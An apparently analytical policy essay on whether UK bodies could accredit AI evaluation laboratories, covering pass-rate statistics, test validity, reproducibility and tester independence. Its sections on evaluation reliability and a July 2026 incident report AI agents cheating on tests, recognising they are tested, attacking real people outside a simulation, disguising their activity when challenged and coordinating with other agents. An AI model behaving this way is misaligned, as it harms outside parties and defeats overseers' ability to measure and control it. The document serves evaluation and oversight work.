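The UK government considered in September 2025 how to raise the quality of private AI assurance. It was worried about what buyers were getting, and cited research suggesting that up to 38% of AI governance tools may use measures that could cause harm. It weighed three options:

- **Professional standards.** An outside body would certify or register individuals who had the right skills.
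- **Process certification.** A firm would obtain a quality mark for a particular procedure, such as a bias audit.
- **Accreditation.** An accreditor would assess the firm itself.

It left the certification of AI products out of the exercise, so none of the options would have produced a certificate for a model.

The government began with professional standards because it thought the market too immature for process certification or accreditation. Process certification is slow and expensive, which would hurt small firms, and it might fix a method in place while experts still disagreed about it. Accreditation requires standards, and few existed. The government conceded that even a regulated profession would be premature, so it started with what such a profession would need first, including a code of ethics and a description of the necessary skills. It suggested certifying auditors first because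 auditing is relatively mature.

This order makes sense for Britain's own market but does little for exports in the short term. A buyer in Ghana can learn something about a tester's training from a professional qualification, but not whether the test works. The government noted that the other two options are based on global technical standards and could help British firms sell abroad.

Progress since then has been slow. The consortium meant to build the profession started in June 2026, nine months after the roadmap, for an initial term of one year. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* lists UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) and the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, among the founding members. AISI is not a founding member, though the consortium also has observers. In September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) described the code of ethics, the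 skills framework and a guide to the information that testers need as still under way. The roadmap promised to open its £11 million innovation fund to applications in spring 2026, but techUK's programme for a meeting on 28 September still presented the opening as upcoming.

The most concrete result is a new Centre for AI Measurement at NPL, which the government funded with £10.5 million. Find Tender's *Centre for AI Measurement* (2026) shows that the government awarded the contract directly to NPL, for four years from April 2026. Horton (2026), in *NPL to lead new Centre for AI Measurement*, calls the centre a central pillar of the innovation fund. If the centre's money comes out of the fund's £11 million, only £0.5 million is left for everybody else. The centre could still do more for accreditation than the rest of the roadmap, because an accreditor needs agreed ways to measure AI before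 it can check whether a laboratory measures well. NPL also sells AI tests, as it did to British police, so it will face the same conflict as AISI if it writes the methods that other testers must follow.

Private bodies have moved faster in certifying individuals. The roadmap criticised the fact that none of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. In August 2026, according to PECB (2026), UKAS accredited PECB to certify people who audit or implement ISO/IEC 42001. This certification qualifies them to work on management systems but does not cover testing a model.

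### What a first accreditation might cover

Every accreditation has a scope, which NIST's *Impartiality* (2022) describes as a list of the specific test methods or services it covers. A laboratory accredited to test the strength of concrete is not thereby accredited to test paint. A foreign buyer who heard that AISI was accredited would therefore learn very little without also seeing the scope.

A credible first scope for AISI would be narrow. It might look like this, with invented figures:

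| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Location | AISI's secure laboratory in London |
| What the laboratory tests | Language models whose weights it holds, each identified by exact version |
| What it measures | The share of 100 simulated hacking tasks that the model completes without human help |
| Method | A written procedure with fixed software, instructions, tools and computing limit, and ten attempts at each task |
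| What it reports | The share completed, the uncertainty of that figure, and every attempt it discarded and why |
| Changes it may make alone | Replacing up to 20 tasks a year, after checking the new ones on reference models |
| Outside the scope | Whether a model is safe, the most it could do with more effort, probing by hand, human uplift studies, and models that AISI can reach only through a developer's interface |

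The limit to models whose weights AISI holds is deliberate, because UKAS could give an open-weight model's file to a second laboratory and see whether it got a similar score. It could not easily do this with an unreleased model, because the developer would have to give a second outsider access. The simulated tasks also matter because, after the incident in August, UKAS would want proof that a tested model could not reach anybody outside the laboratory.

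The allowance for new tasks exists because developers may learn the old ones. If an accreditor required a full reassessment for each change, AISI would be left running an outdated test. There is a precedent in American health software, where a laboratory already accredited by NVLAP can ask by email to update its scope when the government changes its testing rules. According to NIST, the laboratory sends a signed declaration that it complies, supporting documents and a current list of key staff. A lighter process like this depends on trust the laboratory has already earned, so UKAS might reasonably allow AISI fewer changes in the first year.

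AISI could be accredited for this scope without any developer's permission, and a private laboratory could apply for the same scope. A ministry in Ghana could then compare their prices.

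## Whether AI evaluations are reliable enough to accredit

A narrow scope of accreditation for AISI would be easy to write, but its tests would still have to qualify. An assessor working to ISO/IEC 17025 would look for a validated method, stated uncertainty, repeatable results, competent staff and a controlled facility. AI testers can already state their uncertainty if they make the effort, but they find it much harder to show that a test measures what they say it does. In July 2026, AISI also found that it had less control over its facility than it had thought.

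### What 30 passes out of 100 can show

Suppose a model passes 30 of 100 hacking tasks. Those tasks stand in for a much larger set that the laboratory might have used, and a different hundred would probably have given a slightly different score. The Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, estimates how far the true pass rate could plausibly be from the score. If p is the share of tasks passed and n is the number of tasks, the limits of the interval are:

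(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. With an observed rate of p = 0.3 and a sample size of n = 100, the interval runs from about 22% to 40%. If a laboratory used this method in many tests, about 95% of its intervals would contain the true rate.

Suppose a ministry will only approve models with a true pass rate below 35%. A score of 30% on 100 tasks would not be enough to show this, because a model with a true rate of exactly 35% would pass 30 tasks or fewer about one time in six. To bring the upper limit of the confidence interval down to 35%, the laboratory would need the same 30% score on about 350 tasks.

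| Result | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|
| 9 of 30 | 17% to 48% |
| 30 of 100 | 22% to 40% |
| 105 of 350 | 25% to 35% |
| 300 of 1,000 | 27% to 33% |

Running the same 100 tasks ten times each is no substitute for running more tasks. A careless laboratory could count 300 successes in 1,000 attempts and report the interval in the last row, which is entirely below 35%. But if the model solved the same 30 tasks every time and failed the other 70 every time, the repeated runs would add no information about how the model would do on other tasks, and the correct interval would still be 22% to 40%.

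A laboratory that gives a model several attempts at each task has to report how it combined the results. A model that always solves the same 30 of 100 tasks has an average score of 30%, and so does a model with a 30% chance of solving any task on each attempt. If the laboratory counts a task as passed when any of ten attempts succeeds, the first model still scores 30%, but the second scores about 97%. The ten-attempt score matters if a criminal can keep trying, and the average matters if a hospital needs the right answer every time.

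The international network's first best-practice document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers both points. It is for third-party evaluators who run automated tests, in which software or another AI model grades the answers. It recommends that they report uncertainty, work out in advance how many tasks they need, and document how they combine the results of multiple attempts.

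Under the guidance, evaluators should also adjust their prompts and settings on one set of tasks and take the final score from another. Otherwise they may tune the test until the model does well on those questions. NAAIMES calls tuning and scoring on the same tasks "one of the most common and consequential mistakes". As a starting point, it suggests using 70–80% of the tasks for tuning and 20–30% for the final score. A laboratory with 100 tasks would then have about 30 left for the final score, and its interval would widen to that in the first row. The percentages matter less when there are plenty of tasks, so an accredited laboratory would need several hundred and have to keep them private.

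### Whether the tasks measure hacking

The interval accounts only for sampling error, which arises because the laboratory used some tasks and not others. It would be just as narrow if the laboratory had chosen the wrong tasks. A laboratory with a thousand puzzles from student competitions could measure a model's success at puzzles to within three percentage points and still know little about whether the model could hack into a power company. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), when a model completes a task, testers know that it can do at least that much and can predict its score on other tasks from the same set, but it is unclear how far the ability carries over to a different setting.

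A test has construct validity if it measures what it is supposed to measure. NAAIMES asks evaluators to define the ability precisely, justify their choice of tasks, and consider comparing the model's results with those of people or other AI systems. An assessor could check that a laboratory had done all this, but the laboratory might still have the wrong test, because it has no reference model with a known hacking ability to try it on.

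Much of what a foreign ministry would want from AISI is outside the guidance. It doesn't cover interpreting results, building new tests, trying to break safeguards, expert assessment or human uplift studies. It leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other documents, though the AI Security Institute says the network plans to work on agents next. In February the institute reported that network members agreed on the need to test whole systems, but that best practice for doing so was not yet settled. Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) points out that much of the research has concentrated on models, although people use applications built on top of them.

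Even a well-chosen task can give a misleading score if the model cheats. It might search for the answers online, find a solution file left in the test environment, or disable a check it is failing. In July 2026 AISI reported cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If ten of the 30 passes in the example came from copied answers, the model solved only 20 tasks itself, which is below the bottom of the interval. No formula would reveal the copying, so somebody has to read the records of what the model did. AI models can help read them, but people then have to check a sample of the models' judgements.

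A score can also be too low because the model refused a task it could have done or misread the instructions. The version tested may also be less capable than the original, since companies that host models sometimes compress them to save money. NAAIMES warns that two hosts can offer the same model with materially different abilities.

### How the conditions of the test change the score

A laboratory testing a model has to choose the prompt, tools, computing budget and environment. Each choice can change the score by more than the sampling error.

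A prompt that works well for one model may work poorly for another. A laboratory that gives both models the same prompt learns which does better with that prompt, but perhaps not which is more capable. Finding the best prompt for each comes closer to measuring what they can do, but the result then depends on how hard the laboratory's staff searched. NAAIMES lets the evaluator choose between these approaches based on the purpose of the test, and asks for a record of every change.

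Tools and computing have similar effects. AISI reported in December 2025 that better scaffolding, the software through which a model uses tools and works in steps, consistently improved performance on its cyber evaluations, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*. In 2026 AISI and the private evaluator Irregular found that testers need large computing budgets to understand what recent models can do in cyber tasks. AISI later showed that raising the computing limit changes the measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks agents can solve, and how fast the best models seem to be improving.

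An accredited report should therefore state the computing budget with the score, and preferably give scores at several budgets. A ministry would learn more from a hypothetical result of 30% with £5 of computing per task and 55% with £500 than from either score alone. Reporting the budgets would also make it harder for a laboratory to win customers by running a cheap test and reporting a reassuringly low score.

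A model's recognition that it is being tested is harder to deal with, because the laboratory can't set it at a chosen level. In April 2026 AISI described how it put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Despite some initial countermeasures, the agent worked out which organisation was running the test, inferred who one of the human operators was, and pieced together a timeline of some of AISI's research. A model that can do this may also behave better than usual because it knows who is testing it. The laboratory can report when a model writes that it thinks it is in a test, but a model may also notice without mentioning it, and nobody has a good way to measure this.

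If a model behaves differently when it detects a test, the results can support a wrong conclusion about its safety. Suppose a new model attacks outsiders less often than an old one in the same test, but its output more often mentions being tested. The new model may be better behaved, or it may be better at detecting tests. This matters less for tests of ability, because a model that passes has still shown the ability, than for tests of how a model tends to behave. The first accreditations should therefore leave out behavioural tests.

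### Whether another laboratory would get the same result

The network's joint testing exercises look like the proficiency tests that accredited laboratories take, but they have mostly had a different purpose.

The second exercise, published in February 2025, looked at how well models follow safety rules in different languages. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led it, and Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) aimed to test whether results changed with the language of the test and how an AI grader compared with human graders.

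The same nine members took part in the third exercise, on AI agents, in July 2025. Singapore led one part, on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and AISI led the other, on cybersecurity (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026, *International Joint Testing Exercise*).

For the fraud and leakage part, the institutes assembled 158 tasks, half on each risk. Some were harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent jobs with a malicious instruction hidden in a file the agent had to read. A third group, used only for leaks, contained traps such as two possible recipients with the same name. The tools were simulated, so no agent could actually send money or data to anyone. The institutes translated the English tasks into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu, and had native speakers check the translations.

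Two models served as agents, a larger closed one and a smaller one with open weights. Two other models graded the results, and people then graded the same results. One of the grading models officially supported only English. The main measure of disagreement was the share of tasks on which a person and a grading model differed over whether the agent had passed.

This is useful for deciding how far to trust an AI grader, but it doesn't measure disagreement between laboratories. Singapore ran the main tests for everyone, and the other institutes graded and analysed the results in their own languages, though France and South Korea also tried variations. A difference between the Korean and French results could have come from the agent, the translation or the human graders. The human graders could also see the AI graders' verdicts, which may have made them more likely to agree and made the AI graders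 look better than they were.

The pass mark also raises a problem of validity. An agent failed if it refused an innocent task or leaked a password. In the tasks with traps, it could also fail because it couldn't use its tools. An agent that was bad at using tools could therefore get the same score as a dangerous one. Seah and colleagues say that the exercise aimed to learn about methods and that test results were not the main focus, so this is not a criticism of the exercise on its own terms. However, an accreditor could not use it as evidence that different laboratories get the same answer. An outside laboratory also could not repeat it exactly, because the report calls the models only A, B, C and D.

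The cyber part came closer to measuring how much testers differ. Three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran its tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The report separately analyzes changes in the prompt and bugs in the virtual machines (the simulated computers the agents worked on), both of which could cause two laboratories to get different results. But three laboratories are too few to estimate how much testers in general would differ.

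A proper comparison would be fairly cheap. UKAS or the network could send the same open-weight file and written procedure to, say, six laboratories, bar them from conferring, and publish all six scores. The scores would differ, because a model's output can vary from run to run even on settings meant to remove chance. If five laboratories scored the model between 28% and 33% and the sixth scored it at 45%, the organisers could investigate why the sixth differed. If the scores were spread evenly from 15% to 60%, the procedure would not be ready for accreditation, however good each laboratory was.

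Shared software makes close agreement more likely, even on wrong results. Many testers use the AI Security Institute's Inspect, and the institute offers its Engineering Playbook to organisations that want to copy some or all of its testing platform. If all six laboratories used the same program and it graded some answers wrongly, they would agree on the wrong score. At least one laboratory in the comparison should write its own software.

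### How to judge the staff

There is no settled qualification for testing frontier models, so an assessor would have to examine the staff's work. Using the network's guidance, the assessor could ask whether staff read the records of failed runs and checked the AI grader against human judgements. The same guidance supports asking which version of the model they tested, who hosted it, and which version of the test they used. A laboratory that had kept proper logs could answer these questions in an afternoon.

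The assessor could also secretly leave an answer file where a model was likely to find it, and see whether the laboratory noticed that the scores were too high. This would test the laboratory's skill better than a certificate would.

Competent people can still disagree about how much work an evaluation needs. NAAIMES says it is an open question whether a cheaper version of an evaluation counts as good practice, and what evaluators should do first when money is short. A commercial laboratory will face these questions in almost every contract, so an accreditor would have to set its own minimum.

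### What happened at AISI in July

On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving one of its testing systems through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The institute was comparing two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack, and had run seven models a total of 122 times. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents in 10 of those runs had gone beyond the simulation and acted against real people and organisations on the internet.

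AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. In the attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project, Mythos 5 researched the project's maintainers and, when somebody challenged it, edited its earlier activity to look harmless. A human maintainer refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but said that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

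AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, because a real attacker would have it, so they had not broken out of their sandbox. AISI had also switched off the developers' filters and had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task by the intended route, but other agents misbehaved even with correct instructions.

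This was a failure of measurement as well as security. A model that fails because the laboratory gave it wrong instructions gets a low score that doesn't reflect its ability. The runs also affected one another. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same task, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it left behind. Nine of the 43 runs with Mythos 5 involved actions of this kind, but a Wilson confidence interval for that proportion would be invalid because the formula assumes independent results.

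AISI stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. But the activity had begun on 25 July, and the alert came from general security monitoring because AISI was not monitoring the agents' actions as the test ran. AISI also admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had not reconsidered that decision quickly enough as models improved.

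It promised three changes: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring that can block an agent's actions, and a review of how it designs its tests, including checks that agents can solve each task as intended. By 1 October it had made them, though the AI Security Institute described this as only the first phase of the work. It had also said it meant to have METR do an independent review.

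### What the incident means for accrediting a facility

A day after AISI's alert, the private evaluator Irregular also had an incident, during a cyber test of OpenAI's models, according to CyberScoop. OpenAI then said it would review its procedures for outside testing, including how it handles requests for internet access and when a test has to stop.

An accreditation visit in the spring might well have missed the problem. AISI says its choices on internet access and filters were common practice in frontier testing. The best-qualified assessors would have come from other laboratories that made the same choices, so they would probably have seen nothing wrong. They might have caught the faulty prompts if they had happened to look at the right test.

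Assessors now have better criteria. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments*, published in November 2026, covers cyber tests in which agents have tools or network access, or in which testers have weakened the safeguards. It tells organisations to work out how an agent might misuse what it has been given, limit its permissions, use credentials they can quickly revoke, and rehearse an emergency shutdown. It also warns them not to rely only on instructions to the model or on the model's safeguards. An assessor can check most of this directly, for example by having a harmless agent try a forbidden action and timing how long staff take to stop it.

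The facility would need checking more often than a laboratory that tests concrete, because a sandbox that was adequate in June may not be adequate for a model released in September. In September AISI found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The laboratory should therefore have to review its controls before it tests any substantially more capable model, and assessors could confirm at a yearly visit that it had done so.

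Tighter controls can lead the laboratory to underestimate the danger, because a model without internet access may do worse than the same model in a criminal's hands. The laboratory can copy useful parts of the internet into the sandbox, but this takes work and the copy is never complete. The safer, less realistic test is still the better choice for a first accreditation, provided the report states the limitation, because nobody should have to trust a live attack agent while the accreditation scheme itself is new.

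### Whether to accredit now or wait

The argument for waiting is that accreditation would make weak tests seem more reliable than they are. Buyers look at the accreditor's logo and seldom read the scope of the accreditation. A ministry might take "accredited for automated cyber evaluation" to mean that the laboratory can determine whether a model is dangerous, which no laboratory can do reliably. Developers would have a reason to quote low scores from accredited tests, even if the testing budget was small and the model detected that it was being tested.

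Accreditation might also direct money towards whatever is easiest to measure. NAAIMES warns that automation already favours abilities that a machine can grade. If buyers insisted on accredited results, laboratories would have less reason to spend weeks on expert probing, which can find dangers that a fixed set of tasks misses.

Tests may also fall behind the risks. In its guidance of 12 October, the AI Security Institute (AISI) says that AI progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks now appear during development. An accredited test of a finished model would come too late for those risks. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) describes the guidance as a response to gaps in how developers train and evaluate models. The guidance sets out the practices AISI thinks developers most urgently need,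 which gives an accreditor some idea of what is missing but not a standard for assessing a laboratory.

The argument for starting accreditation now is that many of the failures described above are ordinary laboratory failures. Testers use too few tasks, tune on the questions they later report, don't notice cheating, or lose track of which model they tested. Accreditation is good at correcting these failures because somebody outside the laboratory asks for the records. It would also give laboratories a reason to take part in the comparisons that the field lacks. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* describes an emerging consensus that current evaluations fall short and that the gap needs closing promptly. Waiting for mature tests before checking how laboratories work will slow the development of those tests.

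On balance, accreditation limited to procedures is worth trying, because the risk of giving results false authority depends largely on what laboratories are allowed to claim. UKAS could require every accredited report to state the model version, computing budget, uncertainty and known limitations on its first page, and forbid laboratories from using the accreditation mark on any statement that a model is safe. A minister could still misread a report, but the mistake would be easier to point out.

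The argument for waiting holds for the rest of AISI's work. Nobody has shown that two teams of experts probing the same model would reach similar conclusions, or that a behavioural test still works when the model recognises it as a test, so UKAS should not accredit either kind of evaluation yet. Even for automated tests, it should begin with a pilot, as it did for AI management certificates, and include the comparison of six laboratories. If the laboratories' scores are too far apart, UKAS should publish them and not accredit anyone.

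## Who chooses and pays the tester

A comparison of six laboratories could show whether they can measure a model's hacking ability, but not whether they would report results that might lose them customers or embarrass their governments. Nearly every tester claims to be independent, so a foreign buyer needs a way to check the claim.

### Five questions about independence

The buyer can ask who selects the tester, who pays, who sets the scope of the test, who controls publication and who can end the relationship. The answers differ between a private firm hired by a developer, a state institute funded by taxes and one funded by fees.

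| Question | Private firm | Tax-funded institute | Fee-funded institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the tester? | The developer | The government, though the developer decides whether to give access | The client |
| Who pays? | The developer | Taxpayers | The client |
| Who sets the scope? | The developer and the firm, by contract | The institute and ministers, within the access they can get | The client and the institute, by contract |
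| Who controls publication? | Whoever the contract names, often the developer | The institute and ministers, subject to promises of confidentiality | The client, and also ministers or developers if the report contains their secrets |
| Who can end the relationship? | The developer, by hiring another firm next time | Ministers, by cutting the budget, and developers, by withdrawing access | Clients, ministers and developers |

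The developer has a role in choosing and paying the private firm. The firm may still do honest work, and a contract that lets it publish whatever it finds would help a lot. But its staff know that the developer will decide whether to hire it again.

The pressure on the fee-funded institute depends largely on who the client is. A foreign ministry that is thinking of buying a chatbot wants to hear about its faults. A hospital that needs a good report on its own triage assistant to satisfy a regulator would rather not hear about faults, so it would put more pressure on the institute, even for the same fee. But even the ministry may want a particular result if it has already signed the contract for the chatbot or wants a reason to ban a Chinese model.

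Buyers easily overlook a test's scope, but even an honest test can be too narrow to matter. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) gives the example of a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law's scope appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behavior much.

Publishing an evaluation means publishing its methods as well as its results. *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (Wang, 2026) reports that the White House kept even the metrics of its framework for testing frontier models secret. An outsider who heard that a model had done well under that framework would not know what had been measured.

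### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence on whether these arrangements matter comes from audits of factory pollution. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues describe a two-year randomised trial they ran with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India.

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants had needed a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. Under the rules, the regulator recertified auditors every two years and could disqualify any who filed false reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while the work at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

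The sample was all 473 eligible plants in two regions, mostly textile factories. The researchers left 240 under the old system and made four changes for the other 233:

- **Assignment.** They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
- **Payment.** Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to do the work and make a small profit.
- **Checking.** Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
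- **Pay for accuracy.** In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the engineers' earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, low enough to show compliance but not so low as to look suspicious. Across all pollutants, about 29% of readings falsely showed compliance.

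The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, to roughly 5% of readings. Some audit firms worked in both groups, and these firms reported higher pollution at plants that hadn't hired them. This is strong evidence that the arrangement changed what auditors reported, since better auditors moving into the reformed group couldn't explain the difference.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. This result is less certain because a few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of it. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduced the estimate to 0.11. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely changed. The dirtiest plants cut pollution the most, probably because they faced the greatest risk from a regulator that could cut off their electricity.

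The trial tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say how much each contributed. One clue is that reported pollution in the reformed group jumped at the start of the second year, just when pay for accuracy began. Duflo and colleagues argue that higher pay alone would have done little, because an unchecked auditor could have taken the extra money without reporting more accurately.

### What carries over to AI

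The main lesson for AI is that certifying auditors is not enough. Gujarat's auditors were qualified and could lose their certification, but they still filed false reports when their clients chose and paid them. If UKAS accredited AI testers and nothing else changed, the testers would become more competent, but developers could still shop around for a lenient one.

A quote that wouldn't cover the computing for a thorough test should also worry a buyer, however good the tester's reputation. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary about the White House's AI accord, argues that careful auditors need protection from rivals who undercut them by doing the work badly.

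Checking testers' work would be much harder to copy. The engineers in Gujarat could put the same kind of instrument in the same chimney. A second laboratory could similarly repeat an automated test of an open-weight model, but not expert probing done by hand. Paying those experts for agreeing with the checkers could penalize the better team for finding something the checkers missed.

An AI tester also has less need to lie. A Gujarat auditor who wanted to please the owner of a dirty plant had to invent a number, but an AI tester can run a real test with little computing power, fail to find the dangerous ability and report this truthfully. The Gujarat trial provides little evidence on this problem. Its reforms changed who selected, paid and could dismiss the auditor, but the regulator fixed the scope of the audits and where the reports went for both groups.

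Random assignment also needs a large pool of auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the trial, and an audit took three one-day visits. Only a handful of organisations can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and each needs time to learn a developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors in complicated fields could stay with a company for more than a year. A neutral body might assign a tester to a developer for three years and then replace it with another.

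Finally, the Indian plants faced a regulator that could penalise them. AISI cannot penalise developers, so an honest report would change a developer's behaviour only if customers, ministers or the public acted on it.

### The state's own conflicts

Commenters warned the US government years ago that auditors can come to serve the interests of the companies that hire them, according to NTIA's *Fund and Facilitate Growth of the Accountability Ecosystem*. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency, wanted the government to build its own ability to test AI as a backstop, though government testers also have loyalties that can affect their judgment.

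The government's first competing interest is national industry. Britain wants to export AI assurance and attract AI companies. A harsh report on a British start-up would be awkward for ministers, and a glowing report on its foreign rival might be too.

Diplomacy creates a different pressure. If a country in trade talks with Britain paid AISI to test a chatbot from that country's leading AI company, and the chatbot failed badly, British negotiators might want AISI to soften the report's wording or delay its release until after the talks. Allies can also apply pressure, as the American hold on AISI's access showed in September.

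AISI also needs developers' goodwill, though there is some evidence that this hasn't stopped it from criticizing them. Its August incident report named the Anthropic and OpenAI models that had acted against real people. But outsiders can't tell whether AISI has withheld other criticisms.

Individual testers can have conflicts of interest too. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* points out that assessors who come from AI companies may still hold shares in them, and that others may hope for a job at a company they assess. These concerns apply equally to a public institute that hires from the same small group.

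### CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek is a good test of the charge that state testers serve national industry. President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to publish evaluations of Chinese frontier models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes the centre as part of an effort to "secure and advance American leadership in AI". In the same announcement, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the report showed that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous.

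CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. It ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights itself instead of using the company's own service, according to Ticong (2025), in *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. The main findings all favoured the American models:

- The best American model beat the best DeepSeek model on almost every benchmark, and solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks.
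- One American model cost 35% less on average for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.
- Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task.
- With a common trick for getting round safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
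- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford accuses NIST of turning open science into a security scare. He notes that NIST's report contains no evidence of malicious code, backdoors or data theft in DeepSeek's models. This is a fair objection to the word "dangerous", but not to the measurements, which concern how easily other people can misuse or hijack the models. Hartford also makes AI models, so he isn't neutral either.

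Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Commerce Sec. Lutnick says American AI dominates DeepSeek* explains that CAISI had to build its own test for Communist Party narratives because no standard one existed. NIST's announcement mentions no equivalent test of whether American models repeat Washington's narratives. The comparison of safeguards may also be uneven, because a downloaded DeepSeek model comes without any filters that DeepSeek adds to its own service, while a closed American model probably came with some of its developer's protections. This difference matters less to someone who plans to run the weights than to someone who plans to use DeepSeek's service.

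The language of the test also matters. In a later evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, another Chinese model, CAISI found that the model went along with an average of about 26% of party talking points in Chinese but 7% in English. A ministry in Ghana would presumably care more about the English result.

CAISI's later work is harder to dismiss as propaganda. When it evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, it committed to a set of benchmarks beforehand, so it couldn't pick the ones on which the Chinese model did worst. It checked its set-up by reproducing one of DeepSeek's published results, and it disclosed the computing budget for its agent tests. CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, while DeepSeek's figures implied a gap of about two months.

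In the same evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. CAISI published this result even though it reversed the previous year's finding on cost. It also judged that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, was probably harder to hijack than other open-weight models. CAISI's figure of eight months is somewhat less favorable to the Chinese models than AISI's estimate of four to seven, but AISI's covers only cyber tasks, while CAISI's also covers mathematics, science and other subjects.

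So there is little sign that CAISI distorted its measurements, although the administration chose the target and Lutnick used the results to promote American AI. On the five questions, DeepSeek neither selected nor paid the tester, but politicians influenced the scope and the publication. A foreign buyer could reasonably use CAISI's numbers, especially since anyone can download DeepSeek's weights and repeat the public tests, but it would need another source for equally critical testing of American models.

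### A clearinghouse to assign the auditors

In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists published a proposal that resembles the Gujarat reforms. Its authors, Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, want Congress to create a federal clearinghouse that stands between AI developers and their auditors. It would work roughly like this:

1. Audit firms apply for accreditation and have to meet minimum standards.
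2. Developers who opt in pay fees that finance the system.
3. The clearinghouse assigns an accredited auditor to each audit, so the developer doesn't choose.
4. The government oversees the audit firms.

Garcia and Singh would leave the audits to private firms, partly because they think recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence and expertise of federal agencies. Some developers might join, since Anthropic has called for pooled funding of evaluators and safeguards against shopping around for a friendly one, according to fathomai's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.

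One objection is that the scheme is voluntary, so a developer that expects a bad result can stay out, and one that gets a bad result can leave. If five developers paid equal shares, each departure would take away a fifth of the money, so any of them could influence the clearinghouse by threatening to leave. Gujarat's plants could not opt out, or at least risked closure if they did. Governments could reduce this problem by refusing to buy models from developers outside the scheme.

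Developers would also object to having to show unreleased models to a firm they hadn't chosen and might not trust with their secrets. The clearinghouse could let them reject an auditor for good reason, but even a limited veto is powerful in a small field. If only four firms could do a particular test, a developer that rejected two would rule out half of them. Matching auditors to tests by speciality would shrink the choice further, since a good cybersecurity firm may know nothing about pathogens.

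If partisan pressure makes federal agencies unreliable testers, it could also affect the proposed federal clearinghouse, and whoever assigned the auditors could send difficult cases to lenient ones. A buyer abroad would have much the same doubts about the clearinghouse as about CAISI. Somebody would also have to check the auditors' work, as the Gujarat engineers did. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the AI auditors, though her company sells accredited AI assurance and would probably benefit from stricter rules.

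These objections mostly concern how well the clearinghouse would work, and several of the problems they raise are worse under the present system. Developers can already refuse an audit, reject any auditor and stop paying whenever they like. A clearinghouse that only half the developers joined would still improve on the present system for the models it covered.

### OpenAI's dismissals and contact with METR

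Even a well-chosen evaluator depends on the developer's employees to explain how the systems work and where the problems are. A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 raised the question of how freely employees can share this information with evaluators.

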